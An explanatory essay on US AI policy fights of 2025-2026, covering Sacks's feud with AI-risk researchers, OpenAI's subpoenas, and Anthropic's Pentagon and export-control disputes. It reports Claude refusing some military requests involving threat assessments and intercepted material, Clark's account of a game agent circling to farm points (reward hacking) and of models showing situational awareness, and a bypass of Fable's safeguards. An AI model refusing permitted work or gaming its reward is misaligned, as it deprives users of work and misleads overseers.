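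Several descriptions of Ball's role contradict the officials, but they differ about how much he did. The Revolving Door Project, which has no wish to flatter him, says that he "primarily drafted" the plan. 80,000 Hours calls him the plan's main staff writer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) credits him only with "co-authorship", although the foundation was his own think tank and was celebrating his new job. Any of these descriptions could be based on what Ball had said about himself, so they are weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be.

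Statements from when the plan came out are more useful, because nobody yet had a reason to exaggerate or understate Ball's role. The conservative activist Christopher Rufo, who had advised on the order about "woke" AI, publicly congratulated Sacks, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and Ball, in that order, along with "the team". Ball thanked the "MANY people who made this plan what it is". His other government positions also fit badly with the description of him as a junior analyst. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reports that he co-chaired a government-wide subcommittee on AI and the steering committee of a programme that gives researchers access to computing power.

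The officials may still have had a point. The plan appeared under the names of Rubio, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and any of them could have removed what Ball wrote. He could have drafted most of the plan and still lost most of the arguments about its contents. His own account is consistent with this, since he said that being the drafter let him settle disputes between agencies, not that he could overrule his superiors. But he also described the drafting in detail, publicly and under his own name, so dozens of former colleagues could have corrected him. The three officials spoke anonymously, and only after he had insulted the administration. He probably did most of the writing, but it is much less certain how many of the decisions were his.

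## The White House dispute with "doomers" in 2025

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan helped produce the Action Plan, which many AI-risk researchers liked more than they had expected. In the months after its launch, both men argued publicly with those researchers. In August 2025 they said that predictions of imminent general AI had failed. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation, and in November he blamed a few rich donors for Americans' distrust of AI.

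Neither man set out the whole case in one place, but its strongest version is as follows. A few donors fund most of the organisations that warn about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of their members predicted a sudden leap to superintelligence, which has not happened. The rules they want would burden small firms more than large ones, and China would gain from any delay. Someone could believe all of this without thinking that anybody was lying.

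### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance had already made the argument about small firms on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was about AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), his four points were that American AI would remain the world's standard, the administration would oppose excessive regulation, AI would stay free of ideological bias, and it would create jobs. He said AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point.

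The Washington Times (2025) quoted Vance's best-known line, that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. But he also said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", a point Hodges (2025) noted approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

Vance warned that restrictions on AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He said the people demanding the strictest rules were very often those already ahead in the market, and that officials should ask whom a proposed rule would help. He cited the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which he said had left small firms with endless legal costs and led some to block European users. Officials should ask his question about any company's proposal, and they can usually answer it by reading the proposal to see who would have to comply.

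In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, read Vance's speech generously. He took Vance to mean that any safety regulation should be very light, and he looked for common ground on security, since nobody in either party wanted China or Russia to steal American AI. At this stage the two sides disagreed about policy without accusing each other of much.

### After GPT-5

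OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, disappointing many people who had expected a great leap. Two days later Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that no single model now looked likely to dominate. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen, who liked GPT-5 but saw no sign of utopia or destruction in it.

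Sacks argued against the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He reasoned that if this were happening, one company should be pulling away. Instead, the best models scored about the same on tests, and companies kept overtaking one another. Five American firms were competing hard, while open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. Sacks called this a "Goldilocks" situation and admitted that it could change. Krishnan was more certain, writing that the notion of imminent general AI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

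Sacks described the market accurately, and the close race he saw was some evidence against the view that a single company was about to pull far ahead. It was weaker evidence against take-off itself. The theory is that progress speeds up once AI can do most of the research needed to improve AI, which no model could do in August 2025. Both Sacks and his opponents would expect a close race before that point. Most arguments about loss of control do not depend on a single leader either. Five companies could each build a system they did not understand, and competition would give all of them less time to test it.

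The claim that progress had disappointed was easier to check. METR, the nonprofit that grew out of Christiano's evaluation project, estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 fell right on METR's existing exponential trend. Dean Ball, who left the White House that month, also disagreed with his former colleagues. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* quoted his view that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Sacks could have cited a different METR finding in his favour, that AI agents often wrote working code that needed tidying up before anyone could use it.

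Some people in the industry also held views similar to the officials'. In January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build general AI. By August he was saying the term was not useful, according to Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*.

The August judgment on capabilities looked bad within a year. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that the White House opposed a plan to let about 120 companies use it instead of 50. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were considering government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when it was Biden's. (The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the main facts came from the New York Times.)

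Sacks's account of the market has proved more accurate. Several companies were still close to the frontier in 2026, and Moonshot had joined them with Kimi K3. No single system was far ahead of the others by December. But he was wrong to treat competition as a sign that the technology had become less dangerous.

### Clark's speech and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley that autumn and published it in his newsletter on October 13 as *Import AI 431* (Clark 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, Clark said, find "true creatures".

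Part of Clark's evidence was an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. The company was training a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race and instead went round in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, because it could keep collecting points from the same high-scoring barrels. Clark thought language models had the same problem, since developers train them to maximise a score that only roughly matches what people want.

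Clark had two newer worries. The first was that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of "situational awareness", meaning it sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. He said his argument did not depend on whether the model was conscious, because nobody could fully explain or predict the behaviour. The second was that AI was starting to write parts of its successors. He did not call this self-improvement yet, but he wondered where it would lead in a year or two.

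Clark described himself as both an optimist and "deeply afraid". His policy requests were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the public, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

A suspicious reader could find more in the speech. Clark expected some crisis and wanted a transparency regime in place beforehand. He observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He also said that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was just a tool. He too was explaining his opponents' message by their money, though he did not name them or say how much they were spending.

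Sacks replied the next day, accusing Anthropic of having a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He did not discuss the boat, the model's behaviour or any of Clark's requests.

The two sides had disagreed over state AI regulation for months. The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on it, arguing that 50 sets of rules would cause chaos. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after Congress rejected it, endorsed California's SB 53. Amodei had also supported Kamala Harris for president and stayed away from White House technology events. Sacks therefore had reasons to see Anthropic as an opponent, although opposing the administration is not the same as trying to capture a regulator.

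The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He also offered to work with Sacks on a federal standard. A week later Amodei published a long statement that used Vance's words against Sacks. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman had defended the company as "one of the good guys". Hoffman's firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic, so anyone who discounted Clark's speech because of his interests would have to discount Hoffman's praise too.

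People with less at stake also thought Clark meant what he said. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of covering corporate spin to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", and who had little reason to do a competitor a favour, found it obvious that they were sincere. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, added that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government.

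Mowshowitz answered less mildly than Clark. In *AI #138 Part 2*, he called Sacks's post "lying and fearmongering" and said he could not see how Sacks could fail to know that it was false. This too was an attack on motive, and a shaky one, because Vance had made a similar argument in February and a venture capitalist who has watched large companies lobby for years could easily believe it. In the same article, Mowshowitz sensibly urged his readers not to let Sacks provoke them into a partisan fight.

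### Would the rules have helped Anthropic?

A speaker's motive is fair evidence when the audience has to take a claim on trust. Senators could not check what Amodei told them in 2023 about Anthropic's own study of biological weapons, so it was reasonable to consider what Anthropic might gain from alarming them. Motive matters much less when anyone can examine the claim. SB 53 is a public document, so people can work out whom it helps without knowing Clark's motives.

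Regulatory capture through costly rules works because many compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. If a yearly safety report cost $1 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the report, while a startup with $5 million would spend 20 per cent. The large company might be willing to pay if the rule kept the startup out of its market.

But this works only if the startup has to write the report. SB 53's safety-framework rules apply to large developers, and Clark reminded Sacks that Anthropic's own proposal had a threshold to protect startups. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model would not have to write a report, while Anthropic would have to pay for its own. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had praised SB 53 the week before as a good candidate for a national framework.

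The reaction of other companies is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If the law protected the leading firms from competition, several of them should have wanted it, yet Zeff reported that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to endorse it. He also reported that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against it, though Jason Kwon of OpenAI said the company had only suggested ways to make it fit with other standards.

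Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the wave of state bills was even weaker. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had nothing to do with the bills' origins. The company had also asked California to weaken SB 1047 and never formally endorsed the amended bill.

The capture argument is more convincing as a warning about the future. Legislators can lower a threshold, and a company with a large legal department could handle dozens of slightly different state laws more easily than a company without one. Anthropic conceded part of this when it said a federal standard would be best.

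Anthropic might also profit from fear of AI without any new law, because warnings of danger can make its products sound powerful. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that the company raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. The timing is weak evidence that the essay helped, since investors had many other reasons to buy into a company valued at $380 billion.

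Sacks thought AI companies talked about future dangers to bring about regulation, but critics of the industry accuse them of doing it to defend themselves against regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, comparing the companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of disputing the evidence against them. The same speeches can hardly be mainly for both purposes, and people fit opposite motives to them so easily that such explanations deserve little weight.

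Proving that Clark was sincere would not answer every criticism of Anthropic. Albergotti cited Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears an AI catastrophe and accepts that Anthropic's employees fear one too. Shapira still called the company's mission hypocritical, because a firm that builds AI while warning about it makes building AI seem acceptable for everyone else.

### Krishnan's questions

Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, joined the argument the same week. He had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Martin Casado of the same firm had complained to the Senate about "AI Doomerism". Krishnan said AI safety organisations employed smart people, including friends of his, who did good technical work. But he thought they hired too many people who agreed with one another and so filtered the evidence.

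He asked them how many of their employees had a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, below 10 per cent. He also asked why organisations like Open Philanthropy funded most forecasts of when general AI would arrive, and how often the forecasters talked to people who sold or used AI, or to sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He imagined someone in 1997 studying Google's search method, deciding that it could help people make biological weapons, and stopping it.

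These questions were also about motives and money, but they were fairer than Sacks's charge. Outsiders can't easily check a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so they have to rely on the forecaster's judgement. It helps them to know whether the forecaster's colleagues would have spotted a mistake. Krishnan was also asking for something the organisations could do.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, conceded that parts of the field had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise. He thought Narayanan and Kapoor's work was worth engaging with. He also acknowledged that safety groups had lobbied and had influenced the Biden administration, perhaps too much in some people's eyes.

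Mowshowitz, who called this "a better way to disagree", had answers to most of the questions:

- **Staff opinions.** He thought 10 per cent was far too low a bar, though organisations where everyone puts the risk above 90 per cent should seek out other views. People who consider the danger small also have little reason to spend their careers on it.
- **Funding.** Almost nobody else would pay for such forecasts. He would have liked the government to do so, but it had closed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the nearest thing it had to a forecasting department.
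- **Sceptics.** Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a test of AI's ability to do AI research. Kapoor had hosted a panel at the conference where Clark spoke.
- **Google.** Hardly anyone had feared that a search engine would destroy humanity, whereas many people had worried about advanced AI long before it existed.

Experienced forecasters from outside the field, known as superforecasters, had put the danger much lower than AI-risk researchers did. Mowshowitz thought their numbers were nonsense, but he conceded that their disagreement had to count for something, because he would have shouted about the result if they had agreed with him.

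### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also used the courts to ask who paid its critics. Elon Musk had sued the company over its plan to become a more conventional business, and several nonprofits had opposed the plan as well. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven of them. Zeff quoted Kwon's explanation that the groups' opposition had raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

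Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, was having dinner when a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode is a three-person nonprofit that worked on SB 53. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation in October. OpenAI had some grounds for asking Encode about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting him in his lawsuit against the company. But OpenAI also demanded all of Encode's documents and messages about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk.

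Tyler Johnston's case was odder. He is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had helped publish a long critical report on OpenAI. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes two 15-page subpoenas, one for the group and one for Johnston personally. OpenAI asked for information about every donor and for everything he had on its restructuring, which would have included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he would not have minded a question about Musk. Public tax filings showed that the group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, so any funding from Musk that year would have been small.

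James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field he found it hard to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit. He said they would force small groups to pay for lengthy searches or for lawyers to resist them. The judge, who had allowed OpenAI to look into some of Musk's dealings, was reconsidering that decision after seeing how much the company was asking for. Johnston did not have to produce everything. But several insurers then refused to cover his group, at least one because of the dispute, and he described this as another way of limiting speech.

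Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticised his employer. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying that "this doesn't seem great", and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said that he was speaking for himself and would not work there if he doubted the company's commitment to doing good.

Achiam's criticism is more persuasive than most of what people said that month because he had something to lose and nothing obvious to gain. He also objected to a particular action without speculating about his colleagues' reasons for it. Kwon's defence is compatible with that objection, because OpenAI could have been sincerely suspicious of Musk and still have sent demands that were much too broad.

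The subpoenas and Sacks's attack on Anthropic seem to have frightened people. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would talk only anonymously, for fear of retaliation against their groups. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had not received a subpoena, thought OpenAI was wrong to believe in a conspiracy led by Musk, because much of the AI-safety community was highly critical of Musk's company, xAI. Musk lost the lawsuit in May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

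### The billion-dollar claim

In November Sacks blamed Americans' dislike of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the AI-safety movement. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She says that much of their money comes from a few people linked to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She puts the total at more than $1 billion.

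Weiss-Blatt explained how she reached the total in her post on the figures. She started with two earlier summaries of public data, which had come to $500 million and $883 million. To each she added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which both had left out, and got totals of roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute's money therefore makes up about 57 per cent of the lower total and 43 per cent of the higher one. An institute may also hold money for years before spending it.

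AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) counted $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research. Sacks called it "propaganda money", but the figure covers far more than publicity. Some of the foundation's grants supported technical work, such as studying how neural networks work and how to make AI do what people intend.

Still, some of the money did pay for public attention. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, funded by Open Philanthropy and other donors with ties to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME, NBC News and The Verge. The donors also had money in the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Tallinn, like Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt was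 right that much of this movement began with a few rich people. Anyone who reads alarming reports from ten institutes should check whether the same donor paid for them all, because if so, the reports are not ten independent opinions.

That is a reason to check the reports carefully, but not to ignore them. NBC News and The Verge, for example, both covered the OpenAI subpoenas. Kwon had confirmed the subpoenas himself, so a defender of OpenAI could not cast doubt on their existence by pointing to Tarbell's donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a similar point to Roytburg about the risk itself. He said the fact that some wealthy people think AI could cause human extinction "isn't an argument against it".

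As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely their newspapers can criticise official policy. To blame the donors, he would have needed to show that American opinion had changed as their spending rose, or that Americans viewed AI less favourably than people in similar countries where the donors spent little.

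The content of Americans' fears also counts against his claim that donors shaped public opinion by spending a billion dollars. Zeff cited a study in which voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about the catastrophes that worry the donors most.

Weiss-Blatt's second accusation is that effective altruism misled its own recruits. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* collects old forum posts in which prominent members said the movement should talk in public about malaria nets and global poverty, because AI risk would sound strange to newcomers. In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that they should be "kind of quiet about it". These posts are good evidence about how far to trust the movement's description of itself, but they do not show that AI is safe. They also undermine Sacks's charge from October, since people who played down their fear of AI to avoid putting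 others off were presumably not inventing it to sell something.

Weiss-Blatt is less careful elsewhere. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), she objected to a film that put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He has written fan fiction, but he has also written about AI risk for more than two decades, and the description gives readers no evidence about whether he is right.

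At the end of November, the New York Times reported on conflicts between Sacks's government job and his investments. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* (2025) quoted a description of him as influencing policy for Silicon Valley while "simultaneously working in Silicon Valley as an investor". Gizmodo reported responses from his friends, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who praised him as a selfless public servant, and Salesforce head Marc Benioff, who called the Times article "almost strategic sabotage".

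Those conflicts of interest should be treated the same way as Moskovitz's grants. They are a good reason for Sacks to disclose his holdings and for someone else to check his advice, but they do not show that he was wrong about GPT-5.

His opponents' money was no longer unusual by then either. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes Leading the Future, a pro-industry political group, and Public First, a rival that wanted to raise at least $50 million and got $20 million from Anthropic. Sacks later started a political fund of his own. Donors to AI safety may soon have much more to spend, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged shares to charity. Pirate Wires (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, predicts that well over $100 billion will become available if the companies go public at high enough prices. That would strengthen Weiss-Blatt's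 complaint about concentrated funding, which officials were still repeating in September 2026.

### The race with China

Sacks used the Chinese poll figures to argue that pessimism about AI could make America lose the AI race, a point he repeated in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In his view, frightened voters would demand rules that would slow American companies and let Chinese companies overtake them. The country that led in AI would also have an advantage in war and trade, so even a well-meant safety law could leave Americans less safe.

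This is the most serious part of the officials' case, because it would hold even if every donor and researcher had good motives. It applies to some proposals much more than others. An indefinite halt by the United States alone would give Chinese companies time to catch up, which is partly why Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide one. A law like SB 53 takes up some of companies' staff time. Sacks would have had to show that this was enough to affect the race with China, and he had recently praised the law.

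Mowshowitz had a different objection. He agreed that China was a serious concern but thought America was more likely to lose because "those future AIs win it" than because China did. Whether he is right depends on how hard advanced AI will be to control, a long-standing disagreement that polls and donor lists can't settle.

Many of the people Sacks called doomers wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Sacks, as Platformer noted, vocally supported loosening them. This makes the quarrel look even stranger. He was not necessarily being inconsistent, since supporters of sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But China was short of advanced chips, and selling it more of them would probably have helped its AI companies more than a safety report from Anthropic would.

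## Anthropic's conflicts and negotiations with the government in 2026

Sacks's attacks in 2025 did Anthropic little harm beyond lost goodwill, but in 2026 the government acted against the company. In March the Pentagon cut it out of military work, and in June the Commerce Department forced its two most powerful models off the market. Anthropic is unusual among critics of AI policy because it warns that AI could cause a catastrophe but also sells AI to the government and makes products that officials may want to restrict.

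### The limits on military use

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic said in a later court petition that it had given up all its restrictions except two. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

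Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to pick targets on their own, and that large-scale AI surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy. Better models might eventually remove the first objection, but they would strengthen the second, because more effective surveillance is a greater threat to privacy.

The Pentagon rejected the terms as an infringement on the military's authority, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. On this view, the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and a supplier should not add its own rules. Officials also doubted that Claude would do what they asked. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative outlet, describes evidence in the court record that Claude had refused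 some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but a later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad renewed officials' doubts.

Those refusals are a poor argument against the two limits, since a model can read an intercepted message without spying on Americans or firing a weapon. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because an unelected company would be restricting what an elected government could lawfully do. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else, and the Pentagon went much further than changing suppliers.

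In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop the limits. Amodei refused, and the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. On March 4, Hegseth sent two notices designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American business had received that label before. In *AI #159*, Mowshowitz hoped the two sides could at least agree on a smooth switch to other suppliers, and noted that Amodei had apologised for a leaked Slack message. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

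OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety reported that by May the Pentagon had agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies. Yet OpenAI says that its contracts also forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Perhaps OpenAI left the Pentagon more room to decide what counts as a violation, or perhaps officials objected to Anthropic more than to its limits. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing both companies' contract terms.

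### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law defines such a risk mainly as an adversary who might sabotage a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under that law and ruled that it violated the First Amendment. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government.

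The other law is broader and covers anyone able to disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" a system. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". But it thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent tasks the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open and honest restrictions as a supply chain risk.

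Katsas's reading is hard to confine to AI, because most software suppliers control how their products work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. Seventeen former officials from both parties gave a similar warning, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*.

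The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, not for speaking about AI safety. In Lin's account, officials punished Anthropic for criticising them. The difference matters to other critics, such as university researchers, who have no contract to refuse and so have little to fear unless Lin's account is right.

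Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of theologians supported a rehearing. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* reported that a think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. On November 18 the government told the court that the case raised no question broad enough to justify a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on November 20, the court had not decided, and the Pentagon could still keep Claude out.

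### Mythos and the turn towards testing

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government gained a new reason to talk to Anthropic when the company announced Mythos in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software that experts had studied for decades and combine them into a complete attack without help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

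The Center for AI Safety, citing the New York Times, attributed the end of the government's hands-off position to Mythos's ability to speed up complex cyberattacks. Bessent was among the first officials to raise the alarm, largely because such attacks could threaten the financial system. He and Wiles brought Anthropic back into discussions with the White House, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). More than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter asking the government to vet every AI model before release.

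In May CAISI signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, similar to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* says that Krishnan helped broker the deals, which gave the government 30 days to examine a model before its release. Nine months earlier he had dismissed the idea that general AI was imminent, but a model can be dangerously good at hacking without matching people at everything.

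Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it said explicitly that it gave no power to require licences. Just Security argued that the order could not have created a licensing system anyway, since it cited no law that would permit one. But a company may find it hard to refuse an official who can hurt it in other ways. In May the James Madison Institute had warned that vetting would let the White House extract concessions from companies whose revenue depended on its approval.

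### The order of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. That week Amodei called on governments to regulate such models at least as seriously as cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*.

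Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies'.

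There are conflicting accounts of the next 24 hours. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning before the government gave it 90 minutes to act. Administration officials told Cai and Haslett (*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, 2026) that they had spent a day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. All the sources were anonymous, and each side's account made the other side look unreasonable.

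Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export, even if that person works for the company that made it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. An official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick when he realised the letter would have this effect, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

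The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for AI systems that the public uses online.

Anthropic also objected to the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the model had found only a few minor, already known flaws. The company later tested whether eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack, and all eight could. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but a group of cybersecurity experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

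Officials had a reasonable argument in response, that bypassing a model's safeguards matters more when the model is stronger. Even if the first bypass researchers find exposes nothing new, the next could expose a great deal. But this argument applies to every powerful model, and Anthropic warned that nobody could release one if the government demanded safeguards that were impossible to bypass. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

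The dispute also involved an earlier loss of trust. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials thought might be linked to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when officials asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. Amazon's discovery may therefore have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

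### Three weeks of talks

On Saturday, June 13, Lutnick and national cyber director Cairncross spoke to Anthropic co-founder and chief compute officer Tom Brown and head of policy Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026). By Monday, Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department. Dawn reported that the government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States, while Anthropic wanted them back on the market. By Tuesday, the talks had stalled. At the G7 summit in France the next day, Altman sat beside Trump while Amodei sat across the room, next to President Emmanuel Macron.

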